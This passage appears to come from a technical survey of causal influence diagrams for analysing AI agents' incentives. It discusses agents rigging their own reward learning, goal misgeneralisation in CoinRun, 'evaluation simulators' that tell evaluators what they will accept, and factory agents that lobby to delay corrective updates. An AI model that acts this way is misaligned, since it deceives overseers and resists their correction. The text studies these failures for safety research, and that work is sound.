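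Armstrong and colleagues draw a causal graph in which the policy affects the history and the history determines the reward function. This graph fits all three rows of the table. In their graph for uninfluenceable learning, the arrow into the reward function comes from the world, and no path leads to it from the policy. Only the process in the first row can be drawn this way. A graph can therefore guarantee that learning is uninfluenceable, but a path from the policy to the reward function doesn't show whether the agent can rig the result.

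When the four worlds are equally likely, the process is unriggable because two changes cancel out. Asking the father instead of the mother changes the career from banker to doctor in BD and from doctor to banker in DB, and these two worlds have the same probability. If BD had probability 0.3 and DB 0.2, with ¼ for each of the others, asking the mother would yield an average reward of 5.95 and asking the father 5.05. The process would then be riggable, even though the diagram would have the same arrows.

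### What the agents do with their influence

An agent with a riggable process may accept a loss under every reward function it might learn. Suppose that in the third row of the table, asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both functions. The child still asks her, because $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. An agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss. Conversely, Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to accept such a loss.

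Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to earn 1 if the other side wins instead. Either way, its reward function is equally likely to reward a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal.

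Armstrong and colleagues also trained Q-learners in a gridworld version of the career example. They compared an ordinary learner with a counterfactual one, whose correct reward is whatever the mother would say. The banker reward function gives 10 for money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for a stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1. An agent that asks nobody weights the two functions equally.

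| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner's best policy | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Four combinations, equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
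| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner makes a detour to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoids asking a question because the answer would give it a goal that yields less reward. The counterfactual learner does neither, because its reward doesn't depend on whether it asks.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to follow the instructions that people will put in an envelope in an hour can write those instructions itself. If it must instead follow the instructions that people would have written had they never switched it on, writing its own doesn't change what it must do. But people must define such a process carefully in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly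 be riggable.

An algebraic correction can also make any process unriggable. After each action, it adds the reward function expected under a default policy and subtracts the one expected after that action, much as the balancing term does with values. If the default is to ask the mother, who will say "banker", then asking the father gives $R_D+(R_B-R_D)=R_B$, so the child becomes a banker whichever parent it asks. The diagram still has a path from the child's action to the reward function, as it does for the safety-layer agent.

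### Different graphs, same behaviour

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every complete history. The two processes therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour, although only the original has a path from the policy to the reward function.

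For the child with four equally likely worlds, the uninfluenceable counterpart assigns these functions:

| World | Reward function |
|---|---|
| BB | $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ |
| BD and DB | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ |
| DD | $\tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B$ |

If the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in BB or BD, and the average of the two corresponding reward functions is $R_B$. The other answers work the same way. In the counterpart, the agent has no influence over its reward function, but this requires functions that no parent would recommend, such as one that rewards banking and penalises medicine. The theorem applies to the chess player too, so an uninfluenceable learner with suitably strange reward functions would also lose on purpose.

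## Agents trained alike that end up with different goals

In the diagrams so far, the utility node represents what the agent maximises. When the agent is a trained neural network, its designers know only what the training rewarded, and the network may have learned to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward. Two agents can have the same training diagram and learning algorithm, behave alike on every training example, and still act differently when conditions change.

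### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on randomly generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin gave the only reward, 10, and ended the level. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

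In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained on. This happens even though the reward function rewarded exactly what the designers wanted.

In a diagram of the test levels, an arrow runs from getting the coin to the reward, but none runs from reaching the end of the level to the reward. The path criterion therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on reaching the end. The agent still goes there, seemingly because it maximises something other than the utility node.

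A company that was promoting its own remedy reran the experiment and reported explicit rates, although it scored the agents differently from the original study. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a conventionally trained agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with moved coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

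Their own method produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. Both fitted the original rewards equally well, so a person had to choose between them by comparing two pictures. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they randomised the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels. Rohin Shah and co-authors repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and those agents learned to collect coins anywhere.

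Even a single agent may not have a single goal. The agent in the original study had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave much higher estimates at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor went through it in all 114 cases. Apparently the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall.

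In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The trained agent behaves as though keys were an end in themselves, while in the training diagram they are a means to opening chests.

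### Intending an outcome

The concept of intention from *The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors, helps to describe what a trained agent is after. Its formal definition covers SCIMs with a single decision. Suppose the agent follows policy $\pi$ and could have followed $\hat\pi$. Leaving aside a refinement for chance events, it intends the outcomes of a set of variables $\mathbf Y$ if

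$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{\mathbf Y_\pi}]$$

and no smaller set within $\mathbf Y$ satisfies the inequality. On the right, the agent follows the alternative policy, but the variables in $\mathbf Y$ keep the values that $\pi$ would have given them. If the alternative is then at least as good, those values were the agent's reason for choosing $\pi$.

$\mathbf Y$ can contain several variables because an agent can have several reasons for acting. Ward and co-authors imagine Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and who would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three. The donation also signs her up for a newsletter, but the requirement that $\mathbf Y$ be a smallest set excludes the newsletter.

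The refinement for chance events limits the guarantee to particular values of the background variables. Suppose a recommender is rewarded for viewing time, and some users fall asleep with the app running. The recommender doesn't intend the viewing time it gets while they sleep, because it would have got that time whatever it showed.

A reduced version of CoinRun shows how two agents can produce the same outcome when only one intends it. The agent either runs to the end ($D=1$) or stays at the start ($D=0$). $C$ is 1 if it gets the coin, and $E$ is 1 if it reaches the end. Running costs 2. The two agents, which are constructed for illustration, have these utilities:

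$$U_{\text{coin}}=10C+E-2D,\qquad U_{\text{end}}=C+10E-2D.$$

Both agents have the same diagram, with arrows from $D$ to $C$ and $E$, and from all three to $U$. In training, the coin lies at the end, so $C=E$ and both formulas reduce to $11E-2D$. Both agents run and get the coin.

| | Coin agent | End agent |
|---|---|---|
| Utility from running | 9 | 9 |
| Utility from staying | 0 | 0 |
| Staying, with the coin guaranteed | 10 | 1 |
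| Staying, with reaching the end guaranteed | 1 | 10 |
| Running, with the coin outcome of staying | −1 | 8 |
| Instrumental control incentive on the coin | present | present |
| Intends to get the coin | yes | no |

The coin is worth 1 to the end agent, so the incentive is present, but the agent would rather run even if staying also brought the coin.

This calculation uses the agents' utility functions, which an observer of a neural network doesn't have. Ward and co-authors therefore add a behavioural definition that tests whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. If the coin were placed at the start in the reduced game, the coin agent would take it and stay, for a utility of 10 instead of 9, while the end agent would still run. The two definitions agree if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only when that strictly increases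 its utility.

According to the behavioural test, the CoinRun agent trained with varied coin positions intended to get the coin, but the original agent didn't, because it kept going right even when the coin lay directly in front of it. However, the test shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself for the original agent's policy. A full test would have to guarantee every combination of outcomes, which isn't feasible.

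Ward and co-authors also tried the test on GPT-4, then a leading language model. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This is some evidence that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

The result was less clear in another case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the added sentence also named the explosive, so GPT-4 may only then have recognised the instructions, or it may have given more weight to avoiding harm. Unlike an intervention in a causal model, an extra sentence in a prompt can change several things at once.

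### How far past behaviour limits future behaviour

Testing an agent in new conditions may be too dangerous. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can infer about the agent's behaviour in such conditions from the training environment alone. They assume that the agent chooses as if it had a causal model of the world and maximised expected utility under that model. The observer knows the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and knows what follows each decision in training. The agent's model must also be "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment, but it can differ from reality in other respects.

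Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects the patient's health, and five equally common types of patient respond differently. They construct two causal models that agree on everything that happens in training, then suppose that patients also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one value.

| | Expected health, treatment 0 | Expected health, treatment 1 | Choice |
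|---|---|---|---|
| Training, either model | 0.4 | 0.6 | treatment 1 |
| With the second drug, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 | treatment 1 |
| With the second drug, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 | treatment 0 |

Systems with these two models would have the same goal, diagram and training behaviour but would still choose differently, because the models predict different responses for some patients at a blood pressure those patients never had in training. A surprising choice in new conditions therefore does not prove that a system has a different goal. A false belief also explains the behaviour of the language model that mistook an interruption tile for an item to collect.

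The main theorem covers new environments in which an intervention fixes some variables at known values. The observer can rule out a decision if and only if some alternative's lowest expected utility across all grounded models is higher than the decision's highest expected utility across those models.

For the medical system, whose outcome $Y$ is either good (1) or bad (0), the condition for ruling out treatment $d^*$ in favour of $d$ is

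$$P_d(z,\,Y=1)+P_{d^*}(z,\,Y=0)>1,$$

where $z$ is the blood pressure that the second drug produces. The first term is the share of all patients in training who had that blood pressure and did well on $d$. The second is the share who had it and did badly on $d^*$. The sum is $0.4+0.2=0.6$ for ruling out treatment 0 and $0.2+0=0.2$ for ruling out treatment 1, so the observer can exclude neither. If 90% of patients had already had that blood pressure, and the two shares for ruling out treatment 0 had been 0.8 and 0.7, the observer could have been certain that the system would not choose treatment 0.

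The condition can hold only if the new situation was common in training. In the original CoinRun training, the coin never appeared in the middle of a level, so both terms would be zero. With 2% of levels randomised, they could add up to 0.04 at most, which still excludes nothing. Yet this small change made a large difference to what the agents learned. The theorem concerns what the data guarantee for every possible grounded model, but a particular training method may favour some models over others.

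Several further results show what helps an observer and what doesn't:

- If the observer knows which variables will change but has no information about how, behaviour in training rules out nothing at all.
- Data from additional environments can narrow the range of possible choices. A causal diagram can narrow it too, for instance by showing where hidden common causes are absent.
- If the system pursues a proxy instead of the observed utility, the range widens. In the medical example, treatment 1 could be worse than treatment 0 by at most 0.4 according to the system's model. If the observer knows only that the proxy indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where the real measure does, the limit becomes 0.64. If the observer knows nothing about the proxy, it is 1, the whole scale.

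### Honest answers and answers that please the evaluator

The proxy problem is harder when people can't check the results. In June 2026, Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors published *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which uses CIDs to study how developers could train a system to report what it believes about facts hidden from them. In one example, a system judges whether a program is correct. Its answer is the decision $D$, the program's correctness is $Y$, and a human engineer's verdict is $E$. The training reward is 1 if $D$ matches $E$ and 0 otherwise, so correctness can affect the reward only through the engineer's verdict.

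An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most likely to be correct. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report makes an honest call that isn't truthful. Friedl and co-authors prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. In that case, rewarding correct answers also rewards honest ones.

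But an agent can also earn the reward by predicting what the evaluator will think, which makes it an "evaluation simulator".

| Program | Reward for an honest, well-informed agent | Reward for an evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer judges it correctly | 1 | 1 |
| The engineer misses a bug | 0 | 1 |

If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some later, both agents earn the full reward and behave identically until the first mistake. By the impossibility theorem, a training method that does not distinguish between agents with optimal training behaviour may therefore produce the simulator, even though all the feedback was correct.

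The proof compares two utility functions, one that rewards matching the truth and one that rewards matching the evaluator. Both have the same optimal policies under all training conditions, so an agent that always maximises the second also appears to maximise the first until training ends. The same argument applies to the CoinRun agent, because reaching the end of the level and getting the coin were equivalent in training.

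One could express the difference by drawing a separate diagram of each trained agent's own goal, with the arrow into utility starting at $Y$ for the honest agent and at $E$ for the simulator. But neither the training diagram nor an agent's behaviour in training shows which diagram fits that agent.

Friedl and co-authors assume that people and the agent divide the world into the same variables, that each question is about the value of one of these variables, and that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes. The theorem about learnable mistakes also requires a model with one decision and one utility node, in which the answer affects only the utility and no single policy is best under all conditions. It holds for almost all such models.

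The assumption of indifference matters most in practice. The agents in *Goal Misgeneralization* that trained with coins in the last fifth of each level could have earned just as much reward by learning to look for coins only there, but they learned to look everywhere. Training methods do favour some solutions, sometimes the intended one and sometimes, as in the original CoinRun experiment, a different one. The theorem also does not rule out methods that use more than behaviour, and Friedl and co-authors suggest feedback from tools that inspect a model's internal workings.

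### Whether anyone can measure a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, question whether there is an objective fact about what an agent pursues. They mainly target a 2024 measure by Matt MacDermott and co-authors that also uses CIDs. The measure scores how well one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that the agent maximises a given utility function. Random choices get the lowest score, and choices that are always uniquely optimal get the highest.

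Rajcic and Søgaard object that the modeller has to specify the goal first. A mouse that runs towards some cheese may be after that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Each possibility is a different utility function, and one can always add more detail. The modeller also decides what counts as the agent's environment. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate this with two mice in a grid with cheese at one end. Neither mouse knows its own position, but each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and the mice move at the same time.

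If each decision depends on the other, the graph contains a cycle, which a CID doesn't allow. The modeller can treat the situation as a game, but then has to choose whether the mice cooperate or compete. Suppose one mouse moves away from the cheese. In a diagram that leaves out the other mouse's reactions, this looks like a mistake and lowers the score. In a competitive game, it may be a bluff, or the mouse may have a poor sense of smell. To find out which, the modeller has to work out what each mouse expects of the other, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

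Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical of studies that read language models' written reasoning, such as experiments by Greenblatt and co-authors (2024) and Meinke and co-authors (2025) in which models formed goals that departed from their instructions. They doubt that such scenarios reveal much about real use and point out that interpreting the reasoning is subjective. They would rather observe how agents behave together in realistic simulations.

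Researchers who measure goal-directedness causally have answers to part of this. MacDermott and co-authors prove that a system scores zero for any utility function it can't affect, so a stone doesn't count as seeking cheese. In 2025 Everitt and co-authors proposed a way to separate a language model's goals from its abilities. They test the model's abilities in controlled tasks, work out the best behaviour available to a model with those abilities, and compare it with what the model does. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this could resolve several of their technical objections.

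The best reply is that the measure is explicitly relative to a model and utility function. The modeller chooses these, but can't decide whether the resulting predictions come true. The two mice are a weaker counterexample than they seem, because a mouse can't react to a move made at the same moment as its own. If the mice take turns, the arrows in the causal graph run forward in time and there is no cycle. Each mouse's best policy still depends on the other's, so the measure remains hard to compute, but it can still be objective.

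Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their modelling assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. Goals that predict the same choices in every condition tested will still get the same score. Moving right and stopping at the wall were two such goals for the CoinRun actor until the researchers let it run through the wall.

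## What the diagrams leave out and what could be added

The agents compared so far differ in ways that the arrows of their diagrams don't show.

| Pair | What the arrows omit |
|---|---|
| Baseline and safety-layer factory agents | whether the effects of an update add up to zero |
| Persuasion and bait recommenders | whether opinion still matters once the posts are polarising |
| Agents with $U=10D+X$ and $U=\tfrac12D+X$ | the size of one effect relative to another |
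| Matchmakers that rely on ranking and on knowledge | which of two correlated causes the agent has learned to use |
| Q-learning and black-box optimisation under overrides | the learning rule |
| The coin agent and the end agent | the goal the agent has learned |

Extra notation could capture some of these differences, but would require more knowledge or computation. Exact cancellation is a special case, because researchers who study causal graphs usually assume that it doesn't happen.

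### Why cancellation ought to be rare

Researchers often try to infer a causal graph from data. They assume the causal Markov condition, under which only a variable's effects can give further information about it once its direct causes are known. This lets them infer from a missing arrow that two variables are independent in certain circumstances. To infer a missing arrow from independence in the data, they also assume faithfulness. A probability distribution is faithful to a graph if its only independences are those that follow from the graph by the Markov condition. This assumption fails when causal effects along different paths cancel exactly.

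Suppose one more unit of $A$ raises $B$ by 2, and each unit of $B$ raises $C$ by 3. $A$ then raises $C$ by 6 through $B$. If $A$ also lowers $C$ by 6 directly, $A$ and $C$ can be independent even though two causal routes connect them. They would be dependent if the direct effect were −5.99. In general, if the direct effect is $a$, and the effects of $A$ on $B$ and of $B$ on $C$ are $b$ and $c$, the total effect is $a+bc$, which is zero only if $a=-bc$.

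The standard defence of faithfulness is that such a coincidence is extremely unlikely. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved that in linear models, the combinations of coefficients that violate faithfulness have measure zero, so coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of violating it. Carey suggests, by analogy with a similar theorem, that almost every model with the right path has an instrumental control incentive.

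But Andersen (2013) points out in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* that causal systems are not drawn at random. Rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, yet people use them all the time. Andersen's main example is a sea slug that lives in estuaries, where the saltiness of the water changes with the tides. Two kinds of ion pump in its muscle cells together keep the ion balance steady. Outside salinity affects the cells in several ways, but over the range the slug normally encounters, it is independent of the balance inside. Slugs with badly matched pumps would have died out, so evolution favours coefficients that make these effects cancel, even though such coefficients have measure zero.

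Andersen adds that near-cancellation can mislead researchers just as badly. The remaining effect may be smaller than the error of their instruments, or they may take measurements too far apart. For example, if a process regains its balance in 50 milliseconds, a device that takes a reading every 500 milliseconds can miss the disturbance.

### A thermostat and a balancing term

Engineers produce the same pattern on purpose. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows that control systems routinely violate faithfulness, because their job is to hold a variable steady against whatever disturbs it. Kennaway's simplest controller follows two equations:

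$$\dot O=k(R-P),\qquad P=O+D.$$

In a heated room, $P$ is the temperature, $R$ is the thermostat setting, $D$ is the temperature the room would have without heating, and $O$ is the number of degrees the heating adds. The dot denotes a rate of change, so the heating increases as long as the room is too cold, and $k$ determines how fast.

Let the setting be 20 degrees and $k$ be 0.1 per minute. The weather then turns cold, and $D$ falls from 5 to −3.

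| Time | $D$ | Heating $O$ | Temperature $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Just after | −3 | 15 | 12 |
| 10 minutes later | −3 | 20.06 | 17.06 |
| 30 minutes later | −3 | 22.60 | 19.60 |
| 1 hour later | −3 | 22.98 | 19.98 |

The cold directly lowers the temperature by 8 degrees but, within an hour, also raises it by almost 8 degrees by triggering the heating. Someone who measured only the settled temperature might conclude that neither the weather nor the heating affects it.

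Kennaway simulated a faster controller for 1,000 seconds with a randomly varying disturbance. The output's correlation with the controlled variable was 0.002, although each directly affects the other. Its correlation with the disturbance was −0.999, although the disturbance affects the output only through the controlled variable. The first correlation is near zero because the error $R-P$ is proportional to the output's rate of change, and over a long run a quantity that stays within bounds has no correlation with its own rate of change. The pattern would hold under different controller settings.

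Holtman's balancing term also produces a cancellation that holds when the parameters change. In the three-step factory, an update after the first step reduces the discounted income from cars by 17.1, and the balancing term adds 17.1. If electric cars earned 1.5 each instead of 1, the loss and the compensation would both shrink to 8.55. The thermostat adapts in the same way. If its heater lost a fifth of its power, the controller would increase the commanded heating from 23 units to 28.75, and the room would still settle at 20 degrees. By contrast, Holtman's hand-tuned reward for electric cars stops the lobbying at only one value. The measure-zero argument treats the coefficients as independent of one another, so it applies to the hand-tuned reward but not to the balancing term, which the agent calculates from the other quantities.

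The comparison is limited because, as Weinberger (2023) argues in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, self-regulating systems violate faithfulness in a different way from paths that cancel. A thermostat measures its error and keeps correcting it. The balancing term offsets one set of effects with another in a single adjustment, based on the predicted loss from the update, and nothing corrects the adjustment afterwards if that prediction is wrong.

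A small error in the balancing term does little harm in the three-step factory. If the term is always 10% too small, the agent expects 52.49 from building ten petrol cars first and 51.39 from lobbying first, so it still doesn't lobby. It would start to lobby only if the term were more than about 22% too small, because the gain from delay would then exceed the 2 it loses by lobbying. But under the definition of an instrumental control incentive, even the smallest shortfall gives the agent an incentive to influence the terminal. An exactly balanced agent and a nearly balanced one can therefore behave identically, although only the nearly balanced one has the incentive.

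### Full functions

The obvious remedy is to use the full SCIM, which includes everything the diagram leaves out. Its functions and probabilities distinguish the factory agents from each other, the two recommenders from each other, and the agent with $U=10D+X$ from the one with $U=\tfrac12D+X$. They also show whether the child who asks a parent for career advice can rig the answer.

The main advantage of a diagram is that people can use it before they know the numbers, and requiring the numbers gives that up. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes may require 1,024 separate probabilities. The safety-layer agent's reward function is especially hard to write down because it contains two optimal values, which an analyst has to find by solving two other planning problems.

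Splitting a model into parts can reduce the computation needed to solve it, but someone still has to supply the functions. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* gives the example of a consumer who spends money in two periods. Savings are the only link between the periods, so one can find the best second-period spending for each level of savings, then use the results to solve the first period.

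### Signs on the arrows

Around 1990, the computer scientist Michael Wellman proposed a compromise called a qualitative probabilistic network. An arrow gets a plus sign if raising the cause makes higher values of the effect more likely, whatever values the other causes take, and a minus sign if it makes them less likely. If the direction varies or is unknown, the arrow gets a question mark. Signs multiply along a path, so two minuses make a plus. When parallel paths have opposite signs, the total effect gets a question mark.

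For the persuasion recommender, with $U=10+5O-D$, the path from posts to clicks through opinion is positive and the direct arrow is negative. If the recommender is optimal and still chooses polarising posts, it must be gaining clicks through opinion, because the posts directly reduce clicks. The signs and one observed choice therefore establish the instrumental control incentive without any numbers.

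In the bait model, with $U=10+6D+5O(1-D)$, the direct arrow is positive, so the two recommenders have different signed diagrams. But the bait model's diagram doesn't show that the incentive is absent, because a recommender with $U=10+5O+D$ would have the same signs and would have the incentive.

The factory example is harder. One more petrol car adds 2 to the reward under the old payload and subtracts 2 under the new one, so the arrow from production to reward gets a question mark for both agents. Payload functions also have no natural order from low to high. An analyst could avoid these problems by fixing the policy and considering only the update's overall effect on each later reward.

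| Agent | Effect on $R_1$ | Effect on $R_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | − | − | − |
| Safety-layer | + | − | ? |
| Reversed subtraction | − | − | − |

The signs now distinguish the safety-layer agent from the other two. But the question mark would also fit an agent whose balancing term was twice the correct size, and that agent would benefit from causing updates. Signs can show that cancellation is possible, but confirming it requires the sizes of the effects. Signs also can't distinguish $U=10D+X$ from $U=\tfrac12D+X$, because every sign is positive in both.

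### Arrows that hold only in some contexts

Two variables may be independent in one situation and dependent in another. In 1996 Craig Boutilier and co-authors showed how to record this in a causal or probabilistic network by noting which values of other variables leave an arrow with no effect.

In the bait model, the arrow from opinion to clicks would carry the label "only if the posts are neutral". The optimal policy shows polarising posts, so the arrow would disappear. No path through opinion would remain, and the path criterion would correctly rule out the incentive. In the persuasion model, the arrow holds for both kinds of post, so it would remain.

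Applying the label requires knowing which action is optimal. The label is also fragile, because if polarised users gave polarising posts a hundredth of a click more, the arrow would hold in every context and the two diagrams would be the same again.

Labels don't help with the factory's cancellation, because the payload signal affects each later reward whether or not an update has occurred. If the diagram had separate nodes for the current and previous payloads, a label could show that the previous payload matters only when it differs from the current one, as in Holtman's definition of the safety layer. But the agent with the reversed subtraction would get the same label.

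### Utility split along the graph

Causal graphs restrict probabilities, but the usual theory lets people value outcomes however they like. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes that a graph should restrict utilities as well. The proposal starts from the value that $x$ adds when one already has $y$:

$$u(x\mid y)=u(x,y)-u(y).$$

Under the condition, once we know a variable's direct effects, the value that variable adds doesn't depend on any other variable except possibly its causes. Vassend's example is an antibiotic that can relieve symptoms but can also cause an adverse reaction, for which a patient may have a risk factor. Once a doctor knows whether the reaction and the relief will occur, the risk factor makes no further difference to the value of giving the drug. The condition requires the graph to include every shared effect of its variables. If the graph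 left out the adverse reaction, the risk factor would still seem to matter.

Total utility then splits into one term for each variable:

$$u(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\sum_k u\big(X_k\mid \mathrm{Ch}(X_k)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Ch}(X_k)$ stands for the direct effects of $X_k$. Vassend turns this into a procedure for drawing influence diagrams. Each variable with a nonzero term gets its own utility node, with arrows from the variable and its direct effects. The split can save a lot of work. With ten yes-or-no variables that have at most two direct effects each, people need at most about 80 value judgements instead of 1,024. If someone intervenes on a variable, they have to revise only the terms for its direct causes.

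These benefits are useful to people writing down a utility function, but they don't separate the difficult pairs. If the value of opinion alone is the clicks from neutral posts, $10+5O$, then the choice of posts adds $-D$ in the persuasion model and $6D-5OD$ in the bait model. Vassend's procedure draws the same utility nodes and arrows for both. In the bait model with polarising posts, opinion has no effect on total clicks, but the split gives it contributions of $5O$ to one node and $-5O$ to the other, which cancel.

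In the factory, the value of a car depends on the payload signal, so the condition holds only if the graph includes the computed reward as a shared effect of the cars and the signal. Each reward then has its own term, much as in Holtman's diagram, and the terms still cancel when the agent adds them up. The condition also does not distinguish the coin agent from the end agent, because both utility functions are already sums of separate terms for the coin, the end of the level and the cost of running.

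### Mechanism nodes

The additions so far describe the agent's world and reward in more detail. Mechanism nodes show how its policy depends on them. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, add them as follows:

1. Every node gets an extra parent, its mechanism node. The mechanism of an ordinary or utility node contains the function or probabilities that set its value. The mechanism of a decision is the policy.
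2. The modeller states how the agent chooses its policy, given all the other mechanisms. Hammond and colleagues call this a rationality relation. Usually, it requires the policy to maximise expected utility.
3. An arrow runs from a mechanism to the policy if a change in that mechanism alone can change which policies the relation allows.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting the cheese, and choosing left gives it a 30% chance.

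Now suppose that someone changes the rule for the cheese, so that it is on the left nine times in ten.

| What the mouse knows | Choice | Chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|
| It knows about the change before choosing its policy | left | 70% |
| It doesn't know | right | 30% |

The mouse's policy responds to a change only if the change comes before the mouse chooses the policy. An ordinary CID can't show whether a change comes before or after that choice. A mechanised graph can, because it represents changes the agent can adapt to as changes to a mechanism, and other changes as changes only to the value of an ordinary node. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this distinction to several agents, each of which adapts only to the changes it can see.

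The experiments can also reveal what the mouse wants. Kenton and colleagues vary one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and check whether the mouse's policy changes. The mouse responds to both the slipperiness of the ice and the rule for the cheese. When they cut the link between the mouse's position and getting the cheese, it stops responding to slipperiness, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Its response to the rule for the cheese doesn't depend on the cheese affecting anything else, which identifies getting the cheese as its utility. Under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally and break ties consistently, the procedure recovers the correct decision and utility nodes.

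Mechanism nodes expose an ambiguity in the diagram of the redesigned recommender, which maximises predicted clicks. If engineers trained the prediction model on past clicks, a change in how users react to posts would also change the predictions, and through them the recommender's policy. The mechanised graph then has a path from the rule for changed opinions, through the reward function, to the policy. The path is absent if the engineers computed the predictions in a way that excludes changes of opinion, but the CID is the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the usual graphical analysis is reliable only if no arrows run into the mechanisms of non-decision nodes.

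Another example is an actor-critic system, in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. If a modeller treats the critic as the only agent, the resulting diagram wrongly suggests that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. Experiments on the mechanisms would show that the actor's policy adapts too, so the system contains two agents with different utilities. A coarser diagram that merges the two shows the expected incentive to influence reward.

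Mechanism nodes can also represent the learning rule. A rationality relation can describe imperfect optimisation, and Hammond and colleagues use it for agents that settle for nearly optimal policies. By extension, it could describe a learning algorithm. Unlike the graph for Q-learning, the graph for black-box optimisation would then have an arrow from the rule for overriding actions to the policy.

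### The factory agents with mechanism nodes

Neither Holtman nor Kenton and colleagues draw a mechanised graph of the factory agents, but we can infer part of it from S2. The terminal's signals share one mechanism, the terminal rule. If we change that rule, keep the reward function and the rest of the factory the same, and let each agent choose its policy again, the results in the three-step factory are as follows.

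| Agent | If lobbying delays the update | If lobbying has no effect | Arrow from the terminal rule to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | lobbies, for 44.1 instead of 37.1 | builds ten petrol cars | present |
| Safety-layer | builds ten petrol cars, for 54.2 instead of 52.2 | builds ten petrol cars | absent |
| Reversed subtraction | lobbies, for 36 instead of 20 | builds ten petrol cars | present |

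Two trials couldn't establish that the safety-layer agent never responds, but S2 covers every terminal rule that meets its conditions. The arrow found this way separates the safety-layer agent from both the baseline agent and the agent with the faulty balancing term, which no arrow in the original diagram could do.

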